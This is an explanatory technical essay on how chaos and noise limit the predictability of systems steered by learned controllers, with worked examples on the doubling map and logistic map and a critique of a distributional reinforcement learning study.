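# Predictability of systems run by learned controllers, under chaos and noise

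## Trajectories, distributions and averages: what there is to predict

A controller is a device or program that observes a system and acts to steer it. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. Engineers traditionally write a controller's rules by hand, using equations that describe the system. A learned controller, or policy, gets its parameters from training instead. It is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Researchers have applied learned controllers to walking robots, robot arms and fluid flows, often because nobody has an accurate model of the system.

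How predictable a system is depends on what one wants to predict. The trajectory, which is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state, is the hardest to predict. A distribution, which gives the probability of each state or the share of time the system spends there, is easier. A summary statistic is the easiest. It is a single number, such as a mean speed, a success rate or an average return (the total reward along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less). For example, forecasters can use past records to estimate how many days it will rain in a November two years away, but they can't predict which days.

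Averages are also easy to misread. If half the runs score 100 points and the other half score nothing, the mean is 50, which no run scores. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) gives the example of two starting states that differ by the smallest amount a computer can represent, where one leads to the goal and the other to failure.

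### The closed loop

Let x(t) be the state of a system at step t, and let F be the law that carries it to the next state under a given action. The controller is a function g with parameters θ, which for a neural network are its weights. Since the controller picks its action from the state it observes, the system evolves as

x(t+1) = F(x(t), g(x(t), θ)) + w(t),

where w(t) is a random disturbance. Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, write the loop in this form for the case without disturbance. Engineers call the arrangement a closed loop. Course material from Caltech uses the term for any systems connected in a cycle, and "open loop" for the same systems once somebody breaks the cycle.

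With θ fixed, F and g combine into one function of the state, F_θ(x) = F(x, g(x, θ)). The stability of this new system may differ from that of the uncontrolled one. Suppose that a deviation x from a target grows by a fifth at every step without control, and that the controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation it measures. Then F(x, u) = 1.2x + u and g(x, θ) = −θx, so the loop is x(t+1) = (1.2 − θ)x(t). At θ = 0.5, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.7, and it dies out. At θ = 2.5, the factor is −1.3, so the controller overshoots the target by more each time and the deviation grows faster than it would without control. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, lists the ability to stabilise among the good properties of feedback and the risk of instability among the bad ones.

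Chaos can arise in the same way. A pointer on a circular dial has position x, measured in laps from 0 to 1. The pointer stays where it is unless something turns it, so F(x, u) = x + u, leaving out whole laps. If the controller turns the pointer by its current reading, g(x) = x, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 2x(t), again leaving out whole laps. This is the angle-doubling map, a textbook example of chaos, even though the dial on its own is perfectly predictable and the controller is linear.

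### The prediction horizon

To see how quickly knowledge of a path decays, start two copies of a noise-free loop a tiny distance δ(0) apart. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run average rate at which the logarithm of their distance grows:

λ = lim (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0)), with δ(0) → 0 first and then t → ∞.

While the distance stays small, δ(t) is therefore about δ(0)·e^(λt). Neighbouring paths converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. Chaos is bounded deterministic motion with a positive λ. On the doubling dial, every small distance doubles at each step, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. The motion is chaotic because the pointer cannot leave the dial. The overshooting controller also has a positive exponent, ln 1.3, or about 0.26 per step, but it is unstable rather than chaotic because the deviation grows without bound. Young and Pugeault (2024),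 in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found in simulated robots that training can change a machine's exponent.

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, turn the exponent into a time limit. Let δ₀ be the error in the measured starting state and Δ the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast is good until δ₀·e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

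T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The measurement error sits inside the logarithm, so better instruments help very little. These are the horizons for the doubling dial with a tolerance of a tenth of a lap:

| Initial error, in laps | Prediction horizon, in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.6 |
| 0.000001 | 16.6 |
| 0.000000001 | 26.6 |

Each thousandfold improvement in the instrument's precision adds (ln 1000)/λ = 6.91/0.69, or about ten steps, to the horizon, however precise the instrument already was. In a less chaotic loop with λ = 0.05, it would add 138 steps. Many authors quote the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, as the horizon, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe it as the point where predictions lose their meaning. That would put the dial's horizon at 1.4 steps. Strictly, 1/λ is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of 2.7, and the horizon is that time multiplied by ln(Δ/δ₀).

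The formula assumes that errors stay small, and it can be badly wrong when they do not. Boffetta and colleagues couple a chaotic variable, with a small strength ε, to a rotation that is perfectly predictable on its own. The error in the chaotic variable soon reaches its maximum size and from then on acts on the rotation like a series of weak random kicks. The error in the rotation then grows only as ε√t, so its horizon is proportional to 1/ε². The largest exponent of the combined system, close to ln 2, would instead suggest a horizon of a few steps, however weak the coupling. For the same reason, large-scale weather can be forecast about ten days ahead even though small-scale convection gives the atmosphere a large exponent. A horizon therefore depends on which quantity is predicted and how much error is tolerated, and one exponent for the whole system may be a poor guide to it.

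Perfect measurement would not remove the limit, because a small error ε in the equations of a chaotic system soon acts like an initial error of about the same size. Boffetta and colleagues show this by shifting one parameter of the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection. A surrogate model, which researchers fit to data and use in place of the real system, therefore has a prediction horizon of roughly (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε) if its error is ε, even when it starts from the exact initial state.

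### Chaos and noise

Chaos amplifies an initial error, while noise adds a new error at every step. If the dial's controller is off and the pointer drifts at random by about 0.001 laps per step, the drifts partly cancel. The typical error after t steps is then 0.001√t laps, so it takes 10,000 steps to reach a tenth of a lap. With noise a thousand times weaker, it would take a million times longer. Under the doubling controller, an initial error of 0.001 laps reaches a tenth of a lap in under seven steps, and making that initial error a thousand times smaller adds about ten steps.

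Most real loops have both chaos and noise. If the doubling dial receives a random kick of at most σ at every step, then by step t the first kick has doubled t − 1 times, the second t − 2 times, and so on. Together the kicks add up to at most σ(2^t − 1). Noise of size σ therefore adds about as much forecast error as an initial error of size σ, and measuring the starting state more accurately cannot reduce the error from noise.

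In a closed loop noise can enter at three points:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), g(x(t) + s(t), θ) + a(t)) + w(t).

Process noise, w, disturbs the system itself, like a gust of wind on a drone. Sensor noise, s, disturbs the controller's readings. Action noise, a, disturbs its actions. For example, a motor may turn a little further than commanded, or a training program may add random actions to explore.

Sensor noise is comparatively harmless when nobody acts on the measurement. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) describes it as a random process added to the true signal, whereas dynamical noise drives the system. Feedback turns sensor noise into dynamical noise. In the linear example with θ = 0.5, sensor noise changes the loop to x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) − 0.5s(t), so half of each sensor error s(t) enters the state. Setting θ = 1.2 would cancel any deviation in a single step, but it would also multiply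 each sensor error by 1.2. Åström also lists this feeding of sensor noise into the system among the bad properties of feedback.

With noise, a negative exponent does not guarantee a predictable path. Boffetta and colleagues consider a particle in a landscape with two valleys, under constant random shaking. If two copies of the particle receive identical kicks, they draw together, so an exponent computed from them is negative. But if the kicks are independent, the copies eventually end up in different valleys, after a time that grows exponentially with the height of the hill between the valleys relative to the strength of the noise. The independent case is the relevant one for forecasting, because a forecaster does not know the kicks in advance.

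Chaos and noise are hard to distinguish using recordings alone, because both produce irregular fluctuations, broad spectra and correlations that fade quickly. Choi, Chanu and Park (2026), in *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise*, train a recurrent network to predict the next change in a series from its current value, reasoning that only a deterministic rule would make this possible. The squared correlation between predicted and true changes came close to 1 for seven simulated chaotic systems and stayed below about 0.1 for six kinds of noise. Real recordings scored lower than simulated chaos, and Choi and colleagues suspect that the tremor of Parkinson's disease is a mixture of chaos and noise.

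The mixture is unsurprising, and the label may not matter much. Boffetta and colleagues compare a chaotic map with a non-chaotic one that receives noise of size 0.0001. At every scale coarser than the noise, errors grow at practically the same rate in both, so forecasts at those scales have practically the same horizon.

### From paths to distributions

Beyond the horizon, we can still ask how probable each state is. The tool for this is the transfer operator, which carries the distribution of states one step forward. Galatolo and Lippi write it P_θ, because each setting of the controller has its own operator, and the distribution μ evolves as μ(t+1) = P_θ μ(t). The operator is linear even if F and g are nonlinear, so applying it to an equal blend of two distributions gives the equal blend of their separate results. An invariant distribution is one that the operator leaves unchanged, so P_θ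 μ = μ.

A Markov chain with two states is enough to see it work. (In a Markov chain the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state.) Suppose that a delivery robot is either on its path or off it. A robot on the path strays with probability 0.1 per step, and a robot off the path returns with probability 0.4. If p is the probability that the robot is on its path now, the probability one step later is

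p′ = 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p.

If a robot starts on its path, the probability p that it is on the path begins at 1 and then goes to 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and 0.8125. If it starts off the path, p begins at 0 and then goes to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. Both sequences follow p′ = 0.5p + 0.4 and approach 0.8, with the distance from 0.8 halving at every step. Setting p′ = p gives 0.5p = 0.4, so 0.8 is the invariant value. We can't predict where the robot will be at step 50, but the probability that it will be on its path is about 0.8 wherever it started.

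The doubling dial behaves similarly without any randomness. For such maps Baladi (2014), in *Linear Response, Or Else*, gives the transfer operator explicitly: the new density at a point is the sum of the old densities at all the points that land there, each divided by the local stretching. On the dial two points land on every x, and the stretching is 2, so

new h(x) = ½h(x/2) + ½h((x+1)/2).

A uniform density stays uniform under doubling. Suppose instead that a measurement has located the pointer to within 1/1024 of a lap, with every position in that interval equally likely. Ten doublings stretch the interval over exactly one lap, so after ten steps the pointer is equally likely to be anywhere on the dial. This stretching ruins the forecast of the pointer's path, but it also makes the forecast of a uniform distribution correct.

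### Ergodicity, mixing and the response to a changed controller

*Unique ergodicity* means that there is exactly one invariant distribution. The delivery robot has this property, but a robot that never strays and never returns does not, because it stays wherever it starts and so every value of p is invariant. An invariant distribution is ergodic if the time average along almost every path whose starting point is drawn from it equals the average over the distribution. One long recording then gives the same average as many short runs.

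A deterministic chaotic system almost never has exactly one invariant distribution. On the doubling dial, a pointer that starts exactly at 0 stays there, and one that starts at 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so each of these orbits has its own invariant distribution. Mathematicians therefore single out the physical measure, which Baladi describes as an invariant distribution that gives the correct long-run averages for a set of starting points with positive volume, so that a random start has a real chance of landing in the set. For the dial, this is the uniform distribution, which gives the correct averages for all but a negligible set of starts. A trace of process noise removes these exceptions because it knocks the pointer off those orbits.

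*Mixing* means that the present state and a much later one become statistically independent. For the delivery robot, the influence of the starting state halves at every step. This factor of 0.5 is the second eigenvalue of the transfer operator. The largest is always 1, and the distance between the two, the spectral gap, sets the speed of mixing. Having only one invariant distribution does not guarantee mixing. For example, a robot that always strays at one step and returns at the next has p = 0.5 as its only invariant value, but it alternates forever, so its position can always be worked out from its starting state and the number of steps taken.

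*Statistical stability* means that a small change in the controller's parameter θ shifts the invariant distribution only slightly. *Effective quenched linear response for random dynamical systems* (2024) states the condition as the continuity of long-run averages in the parameter. If retraining raises the delivery robot's probability of straying from 0.1 to 0.11, its long-run share of time on the path falls only from 0.8 to 0.4/0.51, or about 0.784. But a robot that strays with a probability of one in a million per step and returns with a probability of two in a million spends two thirds of its time on the path. Swapping the two probabilities changes each by only one millionth, yet the share drops to one third.

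Rudd-Jones and colleagues use the same term differently, to mean that two nearby states lead to nearby distributions one step later. They concede that chaotic systems may violate this property when they are fully deterministic and fully observed, but expect the noise in practical problems to restore it. Noise does not always restore it, because random kicks with the same distribution at both states leave the two average outcomes as far apart as they would be without noise.

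*Linear response* is stronger than statistical stability because it requires the long-run averages to have a derivative with respect to the parameter. *Self consistent transfer operators* (2021) expresses this as an expansion, μ_δ = μ₀ + μ̇δ + o(δ), where δ is the size of the change and the last term shrinks faster than δ. For example, a robot that strays with probability a and returns with probability b spends a share b/(a+b) of its time on the path. The derivative of this share with respect to a is −b/(a+b)², which equals −1.6 at a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. Increasing a by 0.01 should therefore reduce the share by 0.016, and the exact decrease is 0.0157.

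Chaotic systems can also have linear response. Baladi proves this for smooth maps of the circle that stretch distances everywhere. If the dial's controller has a parameter θ close to zero, with g(x, θ) = x + θ sin(4πx), her formula gives the invariant density as 1 − 2πθ cos(2πx), to first order in θ. The long-run average of cos(2πx), which is 1 at the top of the dial and −1 at the bottom, then moves from 0 to about −πθ. A positive θ therefore makes the pointer spend slightly more time near the bottom. We can calculate the size of this shift in advance, even though the same change in θ soon alters each individual path completely.

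This can fail without smoothness. The graph of a tent map is two straight lines that meet in a peak, and a parameter t raises or lowers the peak. In Baladi's examples the invariant distribution depends continuously on t, so there is statistical stability. But for some tent maps and some averages, there are arbitrarily small t for which the average shifts by at least a constant times |t|·|ln|t||. Divided by |t|, this bound is 4.6 times the constant at t = 0.01 and 13.8 times the constant at t = 0.000001. It grows without limit as t shrinks, so the average has no derivative at t = 0. *Quadratic response of random and deterministic dynamical systems* (2019) refers to many deterministic systems whose statistics fail to respond smoothly to quite natural changes.

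This matters for learned controllers because gradient training on a long-run average reward assumes that the average is differentiable in θ. Changing θ directly alters the reward in each state and also how often each state occurs. Without linear response, the effect of the changed frequencies cannot be computed as a derivative.

### Three questions for any closed loop

A system whose path is predictable only briefly can still have orderly long-run behaviour, and one whose path is predictable for a long time can lack it. The path of the doubling dial can't be predicted for long, but almost every start leads to the same distribution, which changes smoothly as the controller changes. The robot that never strays and never returns is predictable forever, but its long-run distribution depends entirely on where it started. The following questions therefore need separate answers for every loop, from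 the logistic map (a one-line chaotic equation) to a language model that reads the results of its own actions.

1. How long is the prediction horizon? The answer depends on the quantity and the tolerance, and on whether λ, noise or model error sets the limit.
2. Is there one long-run distribution, whatever the starting state? This takes both a single invariant distribution and mixing.
3. Does that distribution change smoothly with θ? Statistical stability is the least one can ask for, and linear response is what gradients need.

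## A one-dimensional chaotic map under a learned controller

The logistic map is one of the simplest equations that produce chaos. Biologists use it as a rough model of a population. If x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, next year's is m·x(1 − x). The number m sets how fast the population reproduces, and the factor 1 − x slows its growth as it becomes crowded. Rudd-Jones and colleagues turn the map into a control problem by letting a controller observe x and add a small action a to m:

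x(t+1) = (m + a(t))·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), with m = 3.8 and a between −0.1 and 0.1.

The controller has to bring the state to x* = 1 − 1/m, or about 0.737, and hold it there. This is a fixed point, so a population exactly at x* would stay there without any action. The controller is weak. An action of 0.1 moves the next state by at most 0.025, whereas the uncontrolled state ranges from 0.18 to 0.95.

### The map without control

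Near a state x, the map multiplies small distances by its slope there, m(1 − 2x). At m = 3.8, it shrinks distances near its peak at x = 0.5, where the slope is zero, and stretches them by a factor of 3.4 near x = 0.95. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of ln|m(1 − 2x)| along a path. In simulations at m = 3.8 it is about 0.43, so a small error grows on average by a factor of e^0.43, or about 1.54, at each step.

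With a tolerance of 0.1, an initial error of 0.001 gives a prediction horizon of ln(100)/0.43, or about 11 steps, and an initial error of 0.000001 gives about 27 steps. The map is less chaotic than the doubling dial, so a thousandfold improvement in measurement adds about 16 steps, compared with about 10 for the dial.

At m = 4 we can also work out the long-run distribution exactly, because the map is then the doubling dial in disguise. Let φ be the pointer's position on the dial and set x = sin²(πφ). Then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πφ) cos²(πφ) = sin²(2πφ), so each step of the map doubles φ. The exponent is ln 2, as on the dial, and the dial's uniform distribution turns into the density

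h(x) = 1/(π√(x(1 − x))).

The state spends 6.4% of its time below 0.01 but only 0.64% between 0.495 and 0.505.

Nobody has a comparable formula for m = 3.8. Baladi describes the general shape of the density at chaotic values of m. It has spikes at the points the map reaches by repeated steps from its peak at x = 0.5, with the shape 1/√|x − c| around each spike position c. At m = 3.8 the spikes are at 0.95, 0.18, 0.56, 0.94 and so on. They form because the map is flat at its peak, so a wide range of states around 0.5 lands close to 0.95, and later steps carry these states near the other spike positions.

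### Long-run averages that jump

A small change in m can end the chaos. Suppose the controller chooses a = 0.03 in every state, which raises m to 3.83. Almost every path then settles into a cycle of three states, 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. The product of the map's slopes at these states is 0.33, so the exponent is ln(0.33)/3, or −0.37 per step. Small errors die out, and anyone who knows the phase of the cycle can predict the state forever. This stable cycle exists from m = 3.828 to about 3.841, a range called a periodic window.

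There are infinitely many such windows. *Whitney-Holder continuity of the SRB measure for transversal families* (2013) states that the chaotic values of m form a set of positive length that contains no interval. A randomly chosen m therefore has a positive probability of making the map chaotic, but an arbitrarily small change in m can end the chaos. Simulations also cannot prove that the map is chaotic at exactly m = 3.8, because a very long stable cycle could look like chaos.

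The windows near m = 4 show what this does to long-run averages. For every n ≥ 3, a window close to m = 4 − π²/4ⁿ has a cycle of n states. The cycle goes from 0.5 to nearly 1, drops to nearly 0, and then roughly quadruples at each step until it returns to 0.5. Its states add up to about 1.7 whatever n is, because most of them are tiny. At n = 10 the average is therefore 0.17, and the window lies within 0.00001 of m = 4, where the average is 0.5. As n grows, the windows approach m = 4 and their averages approach zero. Baladi cites a theorem by Thunberg on such sequences, in which the averages of stable cycles at nearby values of m approach those of an unstable cycle instead of the chaotic ones.

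So the map lacks even statistical stability if m can take any value. Leaving out the windows only partly solves this. Baladi reports that Dobbs and Todd found chaotic values of m that converge to another chaotic value while their long-run distributions do not converge. But Baladi, Benedicks and Schnellmann proved that for almost every chaotic m, the averages change continuously over a large set of chaotic neighbours. The change is at most a constant times √t, up to a logarithmic factor, where t is the distance between the two values of m.

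The same theorem shows that square-root changes do occur for some values of m, where the path from the map's peak lands on an unstable cycle. (At m = 4, for example, it goes from 0.5 to 1 to 0 and stays there.) For these values, some averages change by at least a constant times √t along a sequence of nearby chaotic maps. Dividing this bound by t gives 10 times the constant at t = 0.01 and 1,000 times the constant at t = 0.000001. The ratio grows without limit as t shrinks, so these averages have no derivative and linear response fails. The failure is much milder for the tent maps, where the ratio grows only logarithmically.

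We can roughly explain the square root by estimating how much each spike contributes to the change in an average. Suppose the map has stretched distances by a factor S by the time it forms a certain spike. The spike's height is then proportional to 1/√S, and a change t in m moves it by about S·t. At m = 3.8, for example, raising m by 0.001 moves the first spike by 0.00025 and the fifth by 0.0036. The spike's contribution scales as its height times the distance it moves, which is t√S. Later spikes therefore contribute more, until S reaches about 1/t, where the spike has moved across the whole range and t√S equals √t.

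*On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (2016) simulates the map around m = 3.8 and warns that researchers with a limited time series may wrongly conclude that linear response holds, because the small, narrow spikes take a large amount of data to resolve. A program that tunes a constant action by estimating the slope of the average reward could have the same problem, since a finite run would give a plausible number even where the true slope does not exist.

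Linear response also normally fails for this type of map. Baladi proves it for changes that leave the pattern of orbits intact, so that the old and new maps differ only by a continuous relabelling of states. But a typical change to a smooth one-humped map alters that pattern, and so does a change in m.

### Holding the state with small corrections

A controller that reacts to the state can do much more than one that adds a constant. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, observed that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles, and that small, well-timed changes to a parameter can stabilise any one of them. They saw this as a potential advantage of chaos, because small changes let an operator switch a chaotic machine between many cycles but barely affect a machine already in a stable cycle. Their method does not need the system's equations, because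 the operator can estimate the cycle and its slopes from recorded data.

For the logistic map the method takes only a few lines. Let e = x − x* be the deviation from the fixed point. The slope there is 2 − m = −1.8, so without control the deviation changes sides at every step and grows by 80%. An action a adds a·x*(1 − x*), or 0.194a, to the next state. For small deviations,

next e = −1.8e + 0.194a.

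Choosing a = 1.8e/0.194 = 9.28e, or 9.28(x − 0.737), makes the right-hand side zero. The map's curvature still leaves a deviation of about 8.2e² after one step. Starting from 0.01, the deviation falls to 0.0008 after one step, to 0.000006 after two, and to less than a billionth after three.

Since a cannot exceed 0.1, the formula works only if e is at most 0.1/9.28, or about 0.011. Ott and colleagues leave the system alone outside this window and wait for the chaotic path to enter it. If the path visited its whole range equally often, it would enter the window after an average of 36 steps, and halving the permitted action would double the wait. Ott and colleagues found that the waiting time has an exponential distribution and depends sensitively on the starting state, so the time of arrival is not completely predictable, even though the end of the path is.

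Learned controllers can find such corrections by trial and error. *Model-free Control of Chaos with Continuous Deep Q-learning* (2019) trained a neural network to control the Gumowski–Mira map, a chaotic map with two state variables, and averaged its performance over 100 training runs. The network could choose any action within a range, which matters because a controller that can only choose from a finite list of actions cannot remove the chaos near the fixed point.

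For example, suppose the list of actions is −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Near the fixed point, these actions add −0.019, 0 or 0.019 to the next state. The controller can keep the state within about 0.01 of the target by pushing whenever the deviation exceeds 0.005. But within each range of states where the action is constant, the slope of the closed loop is still about −1.8. The exponent is therefore about ln 1.8 = 0.59, which is higher than the uncontrolled map's 0.43. With a tolerance of 0.1, the state is predictable forever because it never leaves the band around the target. With a tolerance of 0.001 and an initial error of 0.000001, the horizon is 12 steps, compared with 16 for the uncontrolled map. A longer list of actions narrows the band but does not change the slope.

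### How noise breaks the control

When Gaussian process noise with standard deviation σ is added to every step, the correction inside the window cancels the old deviation almost completely, so the next deviation is essentially the latest random kick. The state escapes if this kick exceeds 0.011 in either direction. The table gives the chance of escape. The last column is only a rough estimate, because it combines that chance with the 36-step wait for recapture using the formula for the delivery robot's share of time on its path.

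| Noise σ | Chance of escape per step | Average steps until escape | Share of time in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000007% | 14 million | nearly 100% |
| 0.003 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 99% |
| 0.004 | 0.7% | 140 | 80% |
| 0.005 | 3% | 32 | 47% |

With noise two and a half times stronger, control thus goes from near-perfect to working about half the time. Ott and colleagues saw the same alternation in simulations of another chaotic map, where the noisy path stayed near the fixed point except for occasional bursts. They consider the method effective when the path stays near the fixed point for much longer than it takes to return there.

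Sensor noise disturbs the state more than process noise of the same size. If the controller misreads the state by s, its correction is off by 9.28s and the next deviation is 1.8s, so an error of 0.006 is enough to push the state out of the window. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* finds that the method stabilises a logistic map with m = 3.7825 as long as the sensor channel is not too noisy.

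The escapes are also impossible to foresee. *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization*, by Khovanov, Khovanova and McClintock, compares two control methods on the map at m = 3.8 with a window of 0.01. One is the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, and the other is an adaptive method that adds the deviation e to the next state, which changes the slope from −1.8 to −0.8. Under the adaptive method, deviations fade slowly, and an escape usually results from a series of kicks that build on one another. Khovanov and colleagues could recognise the start of such a series and apply a counter-push, which substantially lengthened the average time between failures. Under the Ott, Grebogi and Yorke method, a single kick causes the escape, and because the controller removes every deviation immediately, the earlier path gives no warning.

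They also removed the limit on the action and left the correction on everywhere. The state then returns to the fixed point from anywhere between 0.591 and 0.862. On either side of this interval, starting states that lead back to the fixed point alternate with ones that lead to infinity, and the boundary between the two kinds is fractal. A forecaster who measured such a state imperfectly could not even predict whether the controller would succeed.

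### How noise smooths expectations

Although noise makes a path harder to predict, it also makes the average over many paths less sensitive to the starting state. To see how much less, suppose two starting states are a distance d apart and receive the same first action. Let K be the map's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, which is 3.8 for the logistic map at m = 3.8. The next state from each start follows a bell curve of width σ, and the centres of the two curves are at most Kd apart.

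The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. For two bell curves of width σ whose centres are D apart, it equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls within D/(2σ) of zero. That interval has length D/σ, and the normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π). With D at most Kd, this gives

total variation distance ≤ Kd/(σ√(2π)).

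No later step can increase the total variation distance. We can simulate the two systems jointly so that their states coincide after the first step with probability one minus this distance. If both systems then receive the same kicks, states that coincide remain equal. This holds even if the controller switches abruptly between actions, because identical states always receive the same action.

With σ = 0.005 and d = 0.0001, the bound is 0.03, so after any number of steps, the probability of any event differs between the two starts by at most three percentage points. Without noise, the two paths would be a tenth of the range apart after about 16 steps. The bound also limits how much the expected returns can differ. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, the largest possible return is 100, and the expected returns from the two starts differ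 by at most 3 plus the difference between their first rewards.

The bound is inversely proportional to σ, so it is useless for very weak noise. At σ = 0.00001 the bound is 15, but a total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

Noise also makes the long-run distribution better behaved. Gaussian noise can in principle move the state anywhere (a simulation has to cut off values below 0 and above 1), so there is exactly one invariant distribution, and the state's distribution approaches it from every starting point. Changing m by t moves the centre of the next state's bell curve by at most t/4, which changes the next state's distribution by at most t/(4σ√(2π)). The ten-state window near m = 4 is only about a ten-billionth wide, so noise of any practical size hides its effect. Baladi expects long-run averages to be differentiable in m at every fixed noise level. In her survey, it was an open question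 whether the derivative converges as the noise goes to zero.

### Learning a distribution of returns

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate the expected return of each action in each state. A deep Q-network (DQN) does so with a neural network. After each step, it compares its earlier estimate with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. If a tiny change in the state greatly changes the return, these targets fluctuate and training becomes unstable.

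Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability distribution of the return instead of its mean. QR-DQN, a distributional version of DQN, represents this distribution by its quantiles. Rudd-Jones and colleagues use 201 quantiles. They argue that estimating the distribution makes learning in chaotic systems better behaved, and they support this with two theorems.

The first theorem concerns single noise-free paths. Let γ be the discount factor, K_R the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and K_f that of the closed loop. If two starts are a distance d apart, their returns over T steps differ by at most

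K_R·d·[1 + γK_f + (γK_f)² + … + (γK_f)^(T−1)].

When γK_f exceeds 1, this bound grows exponentially with T. An upper bound only limits how sensitive the return can be, so it cannot establish Rudd-Jones and colleagues' conclusion that chaos forces that sensitivity to explode. With γ = 0.99 and K_f = 3.8, the sum in brackets is about 206,000 after ten steps, but it is about 126 if we use the average growth factor of 1.54 instead of the largest possible one. K_f can also exceed 1 without chaos. At m = 3.83, K_f is 3.83, so the bound still grows exponentially, even though nearly all neighbouring paths converge to the same three-state cycle.

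For the second theorem we need the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand, it is the average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. The theorem assumes that two states a distance d apart lead, under the same action, to next-state distributions with a Wasserstein distance of at most K_P·d. If γK_P is less than 1, it follows that the return distributions from the two states differ by at most

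K_R·d/(1 − γK_P).

In the proof, each step adds a difference in reward of at most K_R·d and passes on the remaining difference multiplied by γK_P, which gives a geometric series with a finite sum. However, the proof assumes that the controller's next actions are the same in both systems, which is wrong where the controller switches from one action to another.

Even where it holds, the second theorem gives no reason to prefer distributions to means, because the mean of a smoothly varying distribution also varies smoothly, as Rudd-Jones and colleagues note. They attribute the advantage of distributions to the training objective, which they expect to produce steadier updates when it compares distributions instead of single numbers.

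### Can noise satisfy the Wasserstein assumption?

With γ = 0.99, the second theorem requires K_P to be below 1.01. Without noise, K_P equals K_f, so the condition fails under chaos. Rudd-Jones and colleagues therefore rely on noise to lower K_P.

Purely additive noise cannot do this, because it leaves the two means as far apart as before. The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the means, since shifting the mean by some distance requires moving the probability mass at least that far on average. K_P is therefore at least as large as the greatest slope of the map, however strong the noise is. On the logistic map at m = 3.8, the slope is below 1.01 in size only for x between 0.37 and 0.63, so the condition fails everywhere else. Random variation in the action does not help either, because the next state is proportional to m + a, so its mean depends on the action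 only through the mean action.

Noise that enters before the nonlinearity can help by making the next state's distribution less sensitive to the current state. Suppose a random disturbance with standard deviation 0.15 is added to x before the map F(x) = ½ + ½ sin(20x), whose slope reaches 10, is applied. The disturbance spreads the state over about a whole wave, and the mean of the next state becomes ½ + ½e^(−4.5) sin(20x), with a slope of at most 0.11. The full distribution of the next state also changes slowly with x, and K_P is no more than about 0.14.

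The logistic map is an exception because it is quadratic. If a disturbance with variance σ² shifts x first, the mean of the next state is m·x(1 − x) − mσ². The noise lowers the whole curve by a constant and leaves its slope at m(1 − 2x). So neither kind of noise makes the assumption hold for this map, which is the one Rudd-Jones and colleagues start with, unless the disturbance is strong enough to push the state outside the range 0 to 1 and the simulation clips it to that range.

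The total variation bound better justifies their claim that noise makes returns regular. It needs only additive Gaussian noise and bounded rewards, and it holds however fast the map expands. But it applies equally to the mean return that DQN estimates, so it gives no reason to prefer QR-DQN.

### The experiments

Rudd-Jones and colleagues compared the programs on four systems. In the logistic map and the Ikeda map, a two-dimensional chaotic map, the controller adjusts a parameter to hold the state at an unstable fixed point. The paper gives the reward for these tasks as the squared distance from the fixed point, which would reward staying away from it, so a minus sign is presumably missing. The other two systems are fluid flows in which a swimmer has to reach a goal but is too weak to head straight for it. It has to use the currents, much like the stratospheric balloons that an earlier distributional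 program steered. The double gyre is a simplified two-dimensional model of ocean currents, and the Arnold–Beltrami–Childress (ABC) flow is three-dimensional. The controller can suppress the chaos in the two maps but not in the flows.

The equations given for all four systems contain no noise term. According to the authors' remark on deterministic systems, the second theorem does not cover these experiments, so the results must be judged without it.

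On the logistic map, after 300 million training steps, DQN and QR-DQN had learned similar estimates of the mean return. DQN's one-step error had many sharp spikes across the states, while QR-DQN's was smoother. DQN's gradients also varied more widely in size and fell as low as one ten-millionth, which is too small for a network to learn much from a step. QR-DQN's gradients stayed within a bounded range. But the two algorithms minimise different quantities, so QR-DQN's smoother error curve is weak evidence that it learns better. The gradients of both also varied irregularly from state to state. Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute this to the fractal dependence of the return on the state, which both algorithms must represent.

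They then ran each program with six random seeds and compared the total reward per episode. In the two maps, QR-DQN's improvement over DQN was marginal or inconsistent. Their explanation is that a successful controller stabilises the map, which brings the possible returns close together, so knowing their distribution adds little to knowing their mean. QR-DQN had a clearer advantage in the flows, where the chaos persists. On the double gyre, it was unstable early in training but eventually settled on what they call an optimal policy, with little variation between seeds. On the ABC flow, it also eventually improved on DQN.

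On the two maps, DQN and QR-DQN "stabilise" the state only in the sense that they can confine it to a narrow band, where its motion is still chaotic. Both choose from a finite list of actions, so the slope of the closed loop at the logistic map's fixed point remains about −1.8. The experiment does not show the remaining chaos because an episode may end as soon as the state is within a set error of the fixed point.

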